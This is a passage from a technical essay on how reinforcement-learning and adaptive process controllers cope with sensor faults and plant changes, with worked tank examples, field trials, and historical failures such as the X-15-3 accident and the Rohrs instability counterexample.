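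In a single-zone building, the temperature violated the limits 0.08 percent of the time without faults, 1.2 percent with one reading in ten false, and 11.2 percent with eight in ten false. The building's slow response greatly helps the policy keep the temperature within limits when most readings are false.

A building with four zones did far worse. The figure for its worst zone rose from 1.4 percent without faults to 9.3 percent when one reading in ten was false and to 60 percent when eight in ten were. One likely reason is that this policy used all four temperatures. If each reading has a one-in-ten chance of being false, all four are right only about two-thirds of the time. The same problem is likely in plants with dozens of sensors, although their faults are usually much rarer.

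When Xu and colleagues lengthened each fault from one minute to five, the single-zone figure rose from 1.2 to 4.2 percent. The larger share of false readings is a simpler explanation for this rise than the persistence of each fault. Five-minute faults falsify roughly 40 percent of the readings, and when 40 percent of readings were false at random, the figure was 3.6 percent. The controller acts only every 15 minutes, so even a five-minute fault is normally over before the next decision. The experiment therefore mostly varied how many readings were false, and it did not test an error that lasts for weeks.

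Energy cost fell as the faults increased, by 11 percent in the single-zone building and 27 percent in the four-zone one, because the faulty readings led the policy to cool less. A manager looking only at the energy bill would have thought control had improved.

### A distillation column through its shutdowns

A different kind of evidence comes from a working plant, where Yokogawa's RL controller ran two valves on a distillation column for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The column, at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, nobody had to take over manually during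 the run, and the column made no off-specification product.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. In its announcement, Yokogawa (2023) reported stable control through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and a 40 percent cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the 40 percent refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it does not apply to the whole plant.

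According to the same announcement, "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications to the plant during the shutdown. PTQ makes the stronger claim that the model resumed operation without retraining.

Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that a new version of the model, "with even higher stability", began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. Yokogawa had modified it using information about the controller's behaviour and data analyses from the plant. The two accounts can both be true if the old version worked for a while after the restart, or if "the same model" refers to the design and not to its exact parameters. But according to the later account, the policy that ran for most of the following year was not the one from the 35-day trial.

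Yokogawa also doesn't describe the modifications, so they could be ones that would matter to the policy, such as a rebuilt reboiler, or cosmetic ones, such as a repainted tank. Without that detail, or figures from before and after the shutdown, an engineer can't tell from the claim how much change the controller tolerated.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa user conference that by 2026 the controller had been in service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, but the report is still useful because few learned controllers have run a chemical process for so long. It shows that engineers can keep one working through seasons, daily changes in feedstock and ordinary maintenance, with fixed limits on its commands and conventional control as a fallback. The same frozen policy may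 not have run throughout, since plant staff have described working on a replacement model meant to hold the level more tightly.

### Cooling plants with daily retraining

The best-designed field comparison is an older one, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane tested an RL controller on the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. One of the trials ran from July to November 2021. For three months at each site, the RL controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor conditions and cooling load. RL used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

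This controls for weather and load much better than three days in Darmstadt could. However, the team retrained its prediction model every day on all the data collected so far, so the savings came from a controller that could adapt to changes in the plant. It is unknown how much of those savings a frozen copy would have lost. Luo and colleagues could not compare versions of their system, because conditions kept changing and each version would have needed its own long run.

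Many conditions changed. Chillers lose capacity to fouling over months or years, and regain efficiency as soon as someone cleans them. The team changed the software that passed commands to the equipment several times during the live trial. The temperature sensors also drifted. Technicians once recalibrated the sensors on the chillers, and the readings from those sensors jumped relative to those from a sensor downstream in the shared pipe.

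That recalibration is the closest case here to replacing a sensor in a system run by a learned controller. Luo and colleagues plot the jump in the readings but give no figures for energy use or temperature control just before and after it.

They do describe how the controller learned to compensate for a miscalibrated sensor. The water in the shared pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), and warmer water within that limit was better. One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so setting the chiller to 45 °F produced water at 43 °F. The RL controller set it to 47 °F and got water at 45 °F.

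Suppose a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor so that the two agree. A policy that still sets 47 then gets 47, which is two degrees over the limit. The faster transmitter on the example tank caused the same problem, because the policy had learned to correct for a fault that was no longer there. Daily retraining would reduce the error, but perhaps not quickly. The plant produced about 300 new samples a day, so after a week the model would have about 2,000 samples from after the recalibration and many more from before it.

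### Sensor error, changed decisions and changed outcomes

Saad Saoud distinguishes three things a study can measure: how far the reading is from the true value, how much the controller's decisions change as a result, and how much the plant's behaviour changes. A large effect on one need not mean a large effect on the others, as the example tank shows.

The effect of a two-degree thermometer error depends on whether the error is constant or alternates. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high leaves the tank 1.78 degrees too cold, as before, and the heater command differs from its correct value by only 1.78 units. If the thermometer instead reads two degrees high one minute and two degrees low the next, the command swings by 27.6 units in each direction, but the temperature swings by only 1.45 degrees either side of the setpoint and averages out to the setpoint.

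The second fault changes the commands about fifteen times as much as the first and does less harm to the temperature. If the liquid mixes in a larger vessel downstream, the swings may not matter at all, whereas the steady 1.78 degrees goes straight into the product. An engineer who compared only the commands would rank the two faults the wrong way round. (The heater might disagree, since large swings every minute will wear out its switchgear.)

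The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, energy cost and temperature control moved in opposite directions. In Darmstadt, emissions seemed acceptable but the supply temperature did not.

On a real plant, the sensor error is often the hardest of these to measure, because finding the true value requires a better instrument. The policy's decisions are easier to measure, because engineers can feed old and new readings to a copy of the frozen policy and compare the commands without sending either to the plant. They can't predict the outcome from that comparison alone, because in a closed loop each command affects the next reading.

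None of these studies is a controlled field trial of a sensor upgrade under a frozen policy, though companies may have run such trials without publishing the results. A trial could use alternating days, as the cooling trials did. Engineers would install the new transmitter beside the old one, have the policy use them on alternate days, and judge both by a third instrument whose readings the policy never receives.

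## Adaptive control: adjusting the controller while the plant runs

Daily retraining let the cooling plants' controller keep up with changes in their equipment. An adaptive controller makes similar adjustments every minute, but usually to only a few parameters.

Work on adaptive control began in the 1950s with aircraft, whose response to the controls changes greatly during a flight. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes a typical design as a control law with adjustable parameters and an update law that changes those parameters using the plant's signals. The update law can adjust the controller's gains themselves, which is called a direct design, or adjust a model of the plant from which software calculates the gains, which is called an indirect design.

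### Estimating the plant and redesigning the controller

The best-known indirect design is the self-tuning regulator, although engineers also build direct versions of it. For the example tank, x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k), it has to estimate a and b. Call the current estimates â and b̂. Each minute, the regulator predicts the next temperature from them and records the prediction error:

ε = x(k+1) − âx(k) − b̂u(k)

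Recursive least squares turns that error into corrections. Write φ for the column of signals (x(k), u(k)) and θ̂ for the column of estimates (â, b̂). Then

K = Pφ / (λ + φᵀPφ)

θ̂ ← θ̂ + Kε

P ← (P − KφᵀP) / λ

P is a two-by-two matrix that represents how uncertain the estimates are, and larger entries produce larger corrections. K divides the correction between â and b̂.

The forgetting factor λ is a number between 0 and 1. The estimates minimize the sum of squared prediction errors, with the squared error from j minutes ago weighted by λ to the power j. (A further term, which fades at the same rate, holds the estimates near their starting values.) Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, report that suitable values typically lie between 0.99 and 0.9999 and that engineers find them by trial and error, because performance is often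 extremely sensitive to the choice. With one reading a minute, a reading loses half its weight in 69 minutes at 0.99 and in about five days at 0.9999. With λ = 1, old readings keep their full weight, so if the heater were replaced after a year of informative data, the estimates would barely change.

The regulator also needs a rule for turning estimates into commands. Let r be how far operators have moved the setpoint from its usual value, and keep counting x from that usual value. The policy u = −8x then becomes u = −8x + 9r, which gives x(k+1) = 0.1x(k) + 0.9r. To get the same response from any tank, the regulator uses

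u = [0.9r − (â − 0.1)x] / b̂

The controller puts the estimates into this formula as if they were the true values, which engineers call certainty equivalence. The formula gives the same command whether b̂ is based on a thousand readings or two.

Suppose the heater has just become 30 percent stronger, so b is now 0.13, but the estimates are still 0.9 and 0.1. λ is 0.99, and P starts at 0.01 times the identity matrix, which treats the old estimates as fairly reliable. Operators raise the setpoint by one degree, lower it again a minute later, and repeat.

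In the first minute x is 0 and r is 1, so the command is 9. The model predicts 0.9 degrees but the tank reaches 1.17, an error of 0.27. Because x is 0, the whole correction goes to b̂. The entry for b̂ in K is 0.01 × 9 / (0.99 + 0.81) = 0.05, so b̂ rises by 0.05 × 0.27 to 0.1135. The feedback gain (the number multiplying −x) drops from 8 to 0.8/0.1135, or 7.05.

| Minute | r | Command | Predicted temperature | Actual temperature | New b̂ | New feedback gain |
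|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 0.1135 | 7.05 |
| 2 | 0 | −8.25 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.1180 | 6.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.76 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.1204 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 0 | −6.58 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.1216 | 6.57 |

Meanwhile, â stays within 0.002 of 0.9. The correct gain for the new heater is 6.15, so the regulator makes about three quarters of the needed change in gain in four minutes.

With no noise, the first two readings determine a and b exactly, since they give two equations in two unknowns. The estimator takes longer because it starts with a small P, which gives weight to the old estimates. If P starts at the identity matrix instead, b̂ reaches 0.1296 after one minute, but a noisy reading would also move b̂ much further.

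The frozen policy still works with this heater, giving a pole of −0.14. Adaptation matters more if the new heater is 2.5 times as strong, because the frozen policy then has a pole of −1.1 and the swings grow. A self-tuning regulator with the same settings raises b̂ to 0.1675 after one minute. This is still well below the true value of 0.25, but it already brings the pole to −0.29.

### Adjusting the gains directly

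Model reference adaptive control is the classic direct design. Engineers specify the response they want as a reference model, and the update law changes the gains, without estimating a or b, until the plant follows the model.

The argument is easiest in continuous time, for a plant with one state:

dx/dt = ax + bu

(The example tank has a = −0.105 and b = 0.105 in this form, with time in minutes.) The reference model is

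dxₘ/dt = −aₘxₘ + aₘr

where aₘ is a positive number that sets how quickly xₘ approaches the setpoint. The controller is u = θ₁x + θ₂r, with two adjustable gains. If a and b were known, an engineer could make the plant match the model exactly by choosing gains θ₁\* and θ₂\* that satisfy

a + bθ₁\* = −aₘ and bθ₂\* = aₘ

Let e = x − xₘ be the tracking error, and let d₁ = θ₁ − θ₁\* and d₂ = θ₂ − θ₂\* be the errors in the gains. Nobody can measure d₁ or d₂, but they are useful in the proof. Subtracting the model from the plant gives

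de/dt = −aₘe + b(d₁x + d₂r)

With the right gains, the bracket is zero and the error dies away by itself. The update law changes each gain in proportion to e times the signal that the gain multiplies:

dθ₁/dt = −γsex and dθ₂/dt = −γser

Here s is +1 if b is positive and −1 if b is negative, and γ is a positive number that sets how fast the controller adapts. In the tank, if the temperature is above the model's while x is positive, the rule lowers θ₁, which reduces the heat.

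To show that this works, engineers construct a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when every error is zero and positive otherwise, rather like stored energy. A suitable one is

V = e²/2 + (|b|/2γ)(d₁² + d₂²)

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −aₘe² + be(d₁x + d₂r) − |b|se(d₁x + d₂r)

Since |b|s equals b, the last two terms cancel. That leaves

dV/dt = −aₘe²

so V can never increase. The tracking error and the gains therefore stay bounded, and so does x if the setpoint is bounded. Integrating the last equation shows that the total of e² over all time is at most V(0)/aₘ. The error also can't change arbitrarily fast, because every term in de/dt is bounded. An error with a finite total square and a limited rate of change has to go to zero, a result that mathematicians know as Barbalat's lemma.

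For the tank, the gains −8 and 9 correspond to aₘ = 0.948. After the heater becomes 30 percent stronger, the matching gains are −6.15 and 6.92. If e starts at zero and γ is 1, the tank stays within about one degree of the reference model at all times, for any bounded setpoint, because V can't increase.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the plant has one state and that the command acts on it immediately. A transmitter that delivers each reading a minute late breaks that assumption, because the plant and sensor together no longer have the form ax + bu. Versions of the proof for larger plants need similar knowledge of the plant. The requirements that Annaswamy and Fradkov list for the standard discrete-time result include knowing the plant's order, its delay and the sign of its gain. The result also requires stable zeros, which typically excludes plants that first respond to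 a command in the wrong direction.

The update law depends on the sign of b through s. If a contractor replaces a valve that opens on a rising signal with one that closes, b changes sign and s is wrong. The two terms in dV/dt then add instead of cancelling, and the update law can drive the gains the wrong way. According to the lecture notes *Adaptive Control*, A. S. Morse conjectured in 1983 that no controller could stabilize even a one-state plant without knowing this sign, and Nussbaum disproved it the same year. Annaswamy and Fradkov caution that some methods that relax such assumptions are less robust because they use very high gains.

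The proof also assumes that a and b are constant and that there are no disturbances. A sudden change in the plant is acceptable if the plant then stays the same for long enough, because the proof applies again from that point with a larger V. If the plant drifts slowly, the controller must adapt quickly compared with the drift. Real plants also have small lags and noise that the model omits, and these can make an adaptive loop unstable even when the proof is correct.

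The proof also doesn't establish that x is the true temperature. Adaptation can restore the loop's dynamic response after a sensor change, but it can't determine the true value. If a technician re-ranges the transmitter so that every deviation reads double, the readings obey y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + 0.2u(k). A self-tuning regulator raises b̂ towards 0.2, roughly halves its gain, and removes the ringing that the frozen policy would cause. But if operators then raise the setpoint by one degree, the true temperature rises by only half a degree. With a thermometer that reads two degrees high, adaptation leaves the tank about two degrees too cold, as integral action does.

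### Why the gains may stay wrong

When e reaches zero, the gains stop changing, whether or not they are correct. Suppose operators hold the tank one degree above its usual temperature, with the gains at −8 and 9, when the heater becomes 30 percent stronger. At a steady x = r = 1, only the sum of the two gains matters, and it has to fall from 1 to 0.77. The update law lowers both gains by nearly the same amount, about 0.12 each. The temperature error disappears, but the feedback gain has moved from −8 to −8.12, away from the correct value of −6.15.

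The condition that rules this out is persistent excitation, and Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, describe it as necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge. In discrete time, Goel and colleagues define it with a sum over a window of N + 1 readings. There must be some N and some positive α such that, for every starting time j,

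φ(j)φ(j)ᵀ + … + φ(j+N)φ(j+N)ᵀ ≥ αI

where I is the identity matrix. (The sums must also stay below a fixed upper bound.) For the tank, this means that no fixed combination of x and u, such as u − 0.77x, may stay near zero throughout a window. One burst of activity at commissioning isn't enough, because the condition has to hold for every window.

A constant setpoint doesn't vary the data enough to identify a and b. If x stays at 1 and u at 0.77, any estimates with â + 0.77b̂ = 1 predict the temperature perfectly. These include the true values, 0.9 and 0.13, but also 0.923 and 0.1, and even 1 and 0, which describe a perfectly insulated tank with a heater that has no effect. The self-tuning regulator divides by b̂, so it can't compute an input when b̂ is 0.

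A varying setpoint satisfies this condition as long as it keeps varying. When operators alternated the setpoint in the earlier run, the ratio of u to x changed from minute to minute, so only one pair of values could fit all the readings. Goel and colleagues point out that a single sine wave is enough for two parameters; more parameters need a richer signal. In one of their examples, an input made of three sine waves switches to a constant after 2,500 steps. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimator then gradually loses information in one direction, because it discounts old data and the constant input provides no new information in that direction.

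Recovery from a disturbance may not help much either. If the setpoint doesn't change and the gain stays at −8, then u is always −8 times x, and the data determine only a − 8b. With the stronger heater, a − 8b is −0.14. A tank with a = 0.66 and the original heater would give the same readings, so the readings don't show whether the heater is stronger or the tank loses heat faster.

Wrong estimates can still give good control. For the tank, estimates of 0.715 and 0.1 are both wrong, yet they give the correct feedback gain of 6.15. Annaswamy and Fradkov emphasize that good tracking doesn't require the parameters to converge. But they also note that when a controller minimizes a quadratic penalty on both state and command, like the one behind the tank's gain of −8, the estimates can settle on false values, and guarantees of optimality need further assumptions.

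Forgetting makes a quiet plant riskier. When x and u are both zero, each update divides P by λ. With λ = 0.99, a single quiet day multiplies P by nearly two million. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls this growth covariance windup. The next noisy reading can then throw the estimates far off.

### Tables, banks of models and deliberate probing

Gain scheduling sets the controller's gains from a measured variable that tracks the change in the plant, so it needs no estimation. Engineers work out suitable gains for several values of that variable and store them in a table. For the example tank, the variable could be the level, read from a gauge. When the tank is half full, its next state is 0.81x + 0.19u, and a gain of −3.7 restores the pole of 0.1 that a gain of −8 gives when it is full. The controller can change gains as soon as the level changes.

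*Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*, a textbook chapter on PID control, recommends gain scheduling over continuous adaptation whenever a measured signal predicts the change. It suggests scheduling on production rate, since time constants and delays often shrink as flow increases. According to *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*, scheduling also eventually solved the flight-control problem that started the field. However, scheduling can't correct for fouling or an unmeasured change of feedstock, because no measured signal is available to select the new settings. It also adds a sensor that a technician can replace and scale incorrectly.

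Multiple-model control suits sudden changes. The controller runs several plant models side by side, switches to the one with the smallest recent prediction error, and then tunes it. Suppose the tank's controller has four models, with b at 0.05, 0.1, 0.13 and 0.2. For a first command of 9 units from x = 0, they predict 0.45, 0.9, 1.17 and 1.8 degrees. The tank reaches 1.17, so one reading is enough to select the right model. The choice takes longer in a noisier plant, and a change that resembles none of the models still requires ordinary adaptation.

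In dual control, which Alexander Feldbaum proposed in 1960, the controller addresses the lack of excitation by creating some itself. Bernhardsson and Åström describe it in *Adaptive Control* as "directing as well as investigating". A certainty-equivalence controller holding the tank at a constant temperature does not disturb it to learn more. A dual controller with a very uncertain b̂ might change the heater power slightly, making the temperature slightly worse for a few minutes, and use the result to control better afterwards. It might also act more cautiously until it has the result. RL has the same trade-off, between exploration and exploitation. Finding the best mix of probing and caution is extremely hard, and Annaswamy and Fradkov call it the grand goal of the field.

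### Adaptive methods in industry

Adaptive techniques are most widely used in industry to tune a PID controller once and then stop adapting. According to *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026), engineers still tune most PID loops by changing the setpoint, looking at the response and adjusting a gain by judgment. An autotuner does the equivalent at the push of a button.

A common method, which *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) traces to Åström and Hägglund in 1984, temporarily replaces the PID controller with a relay. On the tank, the relay would set the heater 5 units below its usual power when the temperature is above the setpoint, and 5 units above when it is below. The temperature then swings 0.263 degrees either side of the setpoint, reversing every minute. Dividing 5 by 0.263 gives 19, which is exactly the feedback gain at which this tank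 becomes unstable. (For the smoother oscillations of most loops, the usual formula multiplies the ratio by 4/π.) With the 30 percent stronger heater, the swing grows to 0.34 degrees and this gain limit falls to 14.6. The autotuner sets the PID gains from the limit and the period of the swing, then switches the PID controller back on.

The relay supplies its own excitation, the test is short, and an operator watches it. Engineers can repeat the test at several production rates to fill in a gain schedule, or use it to initialize a continuously adaptive controller. *Industrial Adaptive Controllers Based on Frequency Response Techniques* (Hägglund and Åström, 1991) describes both uses.

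Annaswamy and Fradkov list uses of continuous adaptation in ship autopilots, cement mills, paper machines, glass furnaces, and several aircraft and guided weapons. But it is much less common than its long history might suggest. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019) asked its industry committee of about 80 people which technologies had had a high impact. Of those who responded, 91 percent said PID had, 62 percent said MPC had, and 18 percent said adaptive control had. For adaptive control, the figure was only about 10 percent among respondents from the process industries, compared with 30 to 35 percent in aerospace. These figures reflect the impressions of a small group rather than counts of installations, but the gap is large.

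Novatune, an adaptive controller from the Swedish company ASEA, arrived around 1980, and researchers thought it might be the end of control research. Tore Hägglund of Lund University, who helped develop several commercial products, recalls in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control* that users struggled to initialize such controllers and choose a sampling interval, and couldn't adjust the tuning by hand. When his group worked with a manufacturer on the autotuner, which they tested at a sugar refinery in 1982, the researchers "wanted something advanced", while the company rightly wanted something simple.

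Disturbances are a deeper problem in process plants. Operators may change a setpoint only when production changes, so most signal changes come from disturbances that the estimator doesn't measure. Suppose the tank is at its usual temperature when someone opens a door, and the draught removes half a degree every minute. After one minute the tank is half a degree too cold and the regulator adds 4 units of heat. The model predicts a deviation of −0.05 degrees, but the tank reaches −0.55. With the same settings as before, the estimator wrongly attributes most of this error to a weak heater, although the heater is working normally. It cuts b̂ from 0.1 to about 0.08, which raises the feedback gain from 8 to 9.7.

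Sticking valves mislead the estimator in the other direction. They cause oscillation, and an adaptive controller tends to respond by lowering its gain, which doesn't stop the oscillation. Hägglund cites a paper-mill audit in which about 30 percent of loops had sticking or loose valves.

Commercial controllers therefore add supervisory logic to the update law. *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation* describes a scheme, similar to the one in a controller called the ECA600, that adapts only for a fixed time after the reading moves quickly enough. The software can also check whether the reading and the controller's command move in the same direction, as they do after a setpoint change, or in opposite directions, as they do after a disturbance. After a disturbance, it can wait until the command dominates the response before it starts estimating. Engineers could add a test signal instead, but they seldom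 do because one large enough to be informative would disturb production.

This logic takes work to design and test, and someone has to understand it when it goes wrong. In *Travels in Process Reality*, Åström calls a self-tuning regulator that works as a magic black box "still a pipe dream". Some products let a person decide whether to apply new gains. Long before it sold RL, Yokogawa offered PID controllers with an adaptive function, the SLPC-181 and 281. In monitoring mode, they calculate and display a new process model and new gains but don't change the gains in use.

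## How adaptive controllers have failed and what was done about it

Engineers flew adaptive controllers before they had a theory of when such controllers are stable. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, call those years "the brave period", when a team would develop an idea, build a system and test it in flight. The worst outcome came on 15 November 1967, when the experimental rocket aircraft X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only flight accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

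### A gain at the edge of oscillation

Of the three X-15s, only X-15-3 carried the MH-96, a self-adjusting controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell. Control surfaces have much less effect in thin air, so a gain that suits one altitude is wrong at another. The MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could at every altitude. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstruct its rule in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. A filter picked out the part of the controller's output near 0.5 cycles per second, where the designers expected instability to appear. The controller lowered the gain if that part exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft.

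On the example tank, this rule would raise the feedback gain from 8 towards the limit of 19, where oscillation begins. If the heater then doubled in strength, the limit would fall to 9.5. With the gain still at 18, the deviation would reverse and become 2.7 times as large every minute until the rule had cut the gain by about half. A relay autotuner finds the same limit, but then sets the gains well below it.

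On its first flight, in December 1961, X-15-3 developed a limit cycle (an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size) in yaw at about 10 cycles per second. The oscillation stopped when the pilot selected a fixed gain.

Barshi, Statler and Orr give the timeline of the 1967 flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Malfunction lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft drifted in yaw while ground control told Adams that everything looked good. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01 and came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces to their limits at full speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

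Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing experiment, which nobody had tested for those conditions. They also think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it, and that the limit cycle would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) add that the electrical and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. On this evidence, the controller contributed most clearly by preventing a recovery from the dive.

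Dydek and colleagues give the MH-96 a larger role. They simulated the aircraft with this controller and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one wing's control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, spun and dived, and the controller's adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. This shows that the MH-96 could not cope with such a fault, but they assumed the fault. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin.

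A controller designed by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky completed the manoeuvre in simulation with the same fault. It combines scheduled gains with a reference model and accounts for actuator limits. When a control surface reaches its limit, some of the tracking error comes from that limit and can't be removed by changing the gains, so the controller subtracts that part before updating them. Dydek and colleagues claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller. One simulated fault can't establish that, particularly when the real accident also involved confusing displays and poor advice from the ground. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they are more careful, describing how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

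### Stable on paper, unstable with two small lags

The MH-96 had no stability proof. By 1980 several adaptive controllers did, and Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how little that could mean on a real plant. Their example is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The first factor is an ordinary one-state plant, dx/dt = −x + 2u. The second adds two heavily damped lags of about a fifteenth of a second each, fast enough that most engineers would leave them out of a model. The controller was a model reference design for the one-state plant alone, much like the one derived for the tank, with 3/(s + 3) as its reference model.

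The one-state plant is stable under any negative feedback gain, however large. With the two lags included, a fixed gain of about 17 makes the loop oscillate at 16.1 radians per second (2.6 cycles per second), and any higher gain makes it unstable. The stability proof allows the gains to settle at any finite value because it assumes the one-state plant, where a high gain does no harm.

Rohrs and colleagues started the feedback gain at 0.65 and simulated the following cases.

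| Setpoint | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | Settles |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output looks settled while the gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | The same, but more slowly |

The last case is the easiest to follow, because a constant disturbance in the measured output is just a sensor offset. With the setpoint at zero, the reference model's output is also zero, so the tracking error equals the reading y. The update law multiplies the error by the reading, which gives

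dθ₁/dt = −γy²

The right-hand side is never positive. As long as the reading isn't exactly zero, the feedback gain can only grow.

Suppose the example tank uses this update law with γ = 1, and its thermometer reads two degrees high. At a feedback gain of K, the displayed error settles at 2/(1 + K), so K grows by 4/(1 + K)² each minute. K rises from 8 to 19 in about ten hours, and then the tank, which is sampled once a minute, becomes unstable. Over those ten hours the displayed error falls from 0.22 to 0.10 degrees, so an operator would think control was improving.

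Halving the offset makes the drift take four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues report the same inverse-square relation and stress that a smaller disturbance delays the instability but doesn't prevent it. Filtering the output or the error didn't prevent it either. With less well-damped lags, a disturbance a fifth as large destabilized the loop in about the same time.

The cases at 16.1 radians per second fail for a different reason. The update law multiplies two signals, integrates the product, and multiplies again. If both signals contain the same sine wave, their product has a constant part, whose integral grows for as long as the wave lasts. The adaptive loop therefore responds more and more strongly at that frequency. At 16.1 radians per second the plant delays its response by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error. The first simulation became unstable while both gains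 were still at values that would have kept the system stable if held fixed.

The proof excludes all this by assuming, roughly, that the controlled plant's output never lags its input by more than a quarter of a cycle. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that small "parasitic" time constants, which every real plant has, are enough to violate that assumption.

### The replies

The journal printed a reply from Karl Johan Åström directly after the paper. Åström argued that the constant setpoint caused the trouble by letting the gains drift along a line of equally good values until they reach the unstable region. A sine wave of low enough frequency and large enough amplitude determines both gains and stops the drift.

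Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of this. They noted that their first simulation already had as much excitation as the standard condition requires, but at a frequency where the model was wrong. The excitation therefore has to be strong at low frequencies, where the model is right, and even then the tolerable modelling error may be extremely small. They had also softened their conclusion. In an earlier version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In the 1985 version, they limited this to the algorithms as published, and recommended them only where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, such as by switching to a known stable backup controller.

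Most process plants hold a constant setpoint for good commercial reasons. For these plants, Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding a test signal or switching adaptation off. He thereby conceded much of the practical objection to the published algorithms, which did neither.

### Bursting and windup

In a self-tuning regulator, drifting parameter estimates can cause bursts of oscillation. Suppose the tank sits one degree above its usual temperature for days, with x and u both equal to 1. The readings then show only that â + b̂ = 1. Noise can move the estimates from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.955 and 0.045 without making the predictions noticeably worse. But this raises the feedback gain, (â − 0.1)/b̂, from 8 to 19, and the tank starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the information needed to separate â from b̂, so the estimates return to about 0.9 and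 0.1 and the tank settles. Then the drift begins again. An operator would see days of calm with an occasional unexplained burst of oscillation.

Covariance windup makes the next disturbance more dangerous. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, P grows about 24,000-fold over 500 samples without excitation, which is a little over eight hours on the tank. If P started at 0.01 times the identity matrix, it would end at about 244 times the identity matrix.

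Now someone opens the door, and the same draught as before cools the tank by half a degree each minute. With a small P, the draught moved b̂ only from 0.1 to about 0.08. With the enlarged P, b̂ falls to −0.023, which would mean that the heater cools the tank. The next command is therefore 19 units below the usual heater power, and a minute later the tank is 2.9 degrees too cold.

### The cures and their costs

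A dead zone stops the updates whenever the error is smaller than a threshold, which engineers set just above the largest error that disturbances should cause. For the drifting tank, a threshold of 0.25 degrees is enough, because the measured error starts at 0.22 degrees. With a three-degree offset, the gain would rise from 8 to 11 and then stop. But the controller never corrects an error inside the zone, and engineers must know how large the disturbances are.

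Leakage, or sigma-modification, adds a term to the update law that pulls every parameter towards zero. In the notation of Gaudio and colleagues, the update is proportional to the usual gradient plus σθ. With σ = 0.005, the gain of the drifting tank settles at about 8.6. However, the pull continues even when nothing is wrong. On a quiet night with an accurate thermometer, the gain halves every 2.3 hours and would be below 1 by morning. On a plant that is unstable without control, this loss of gain could itself cause bursts. Engineers can make the parameters leak towards a trusted earlier value instead, but this biases the controller towards the old plant. They can also scale the leak with the size of the error (e-modification), so that it fades when control is good.

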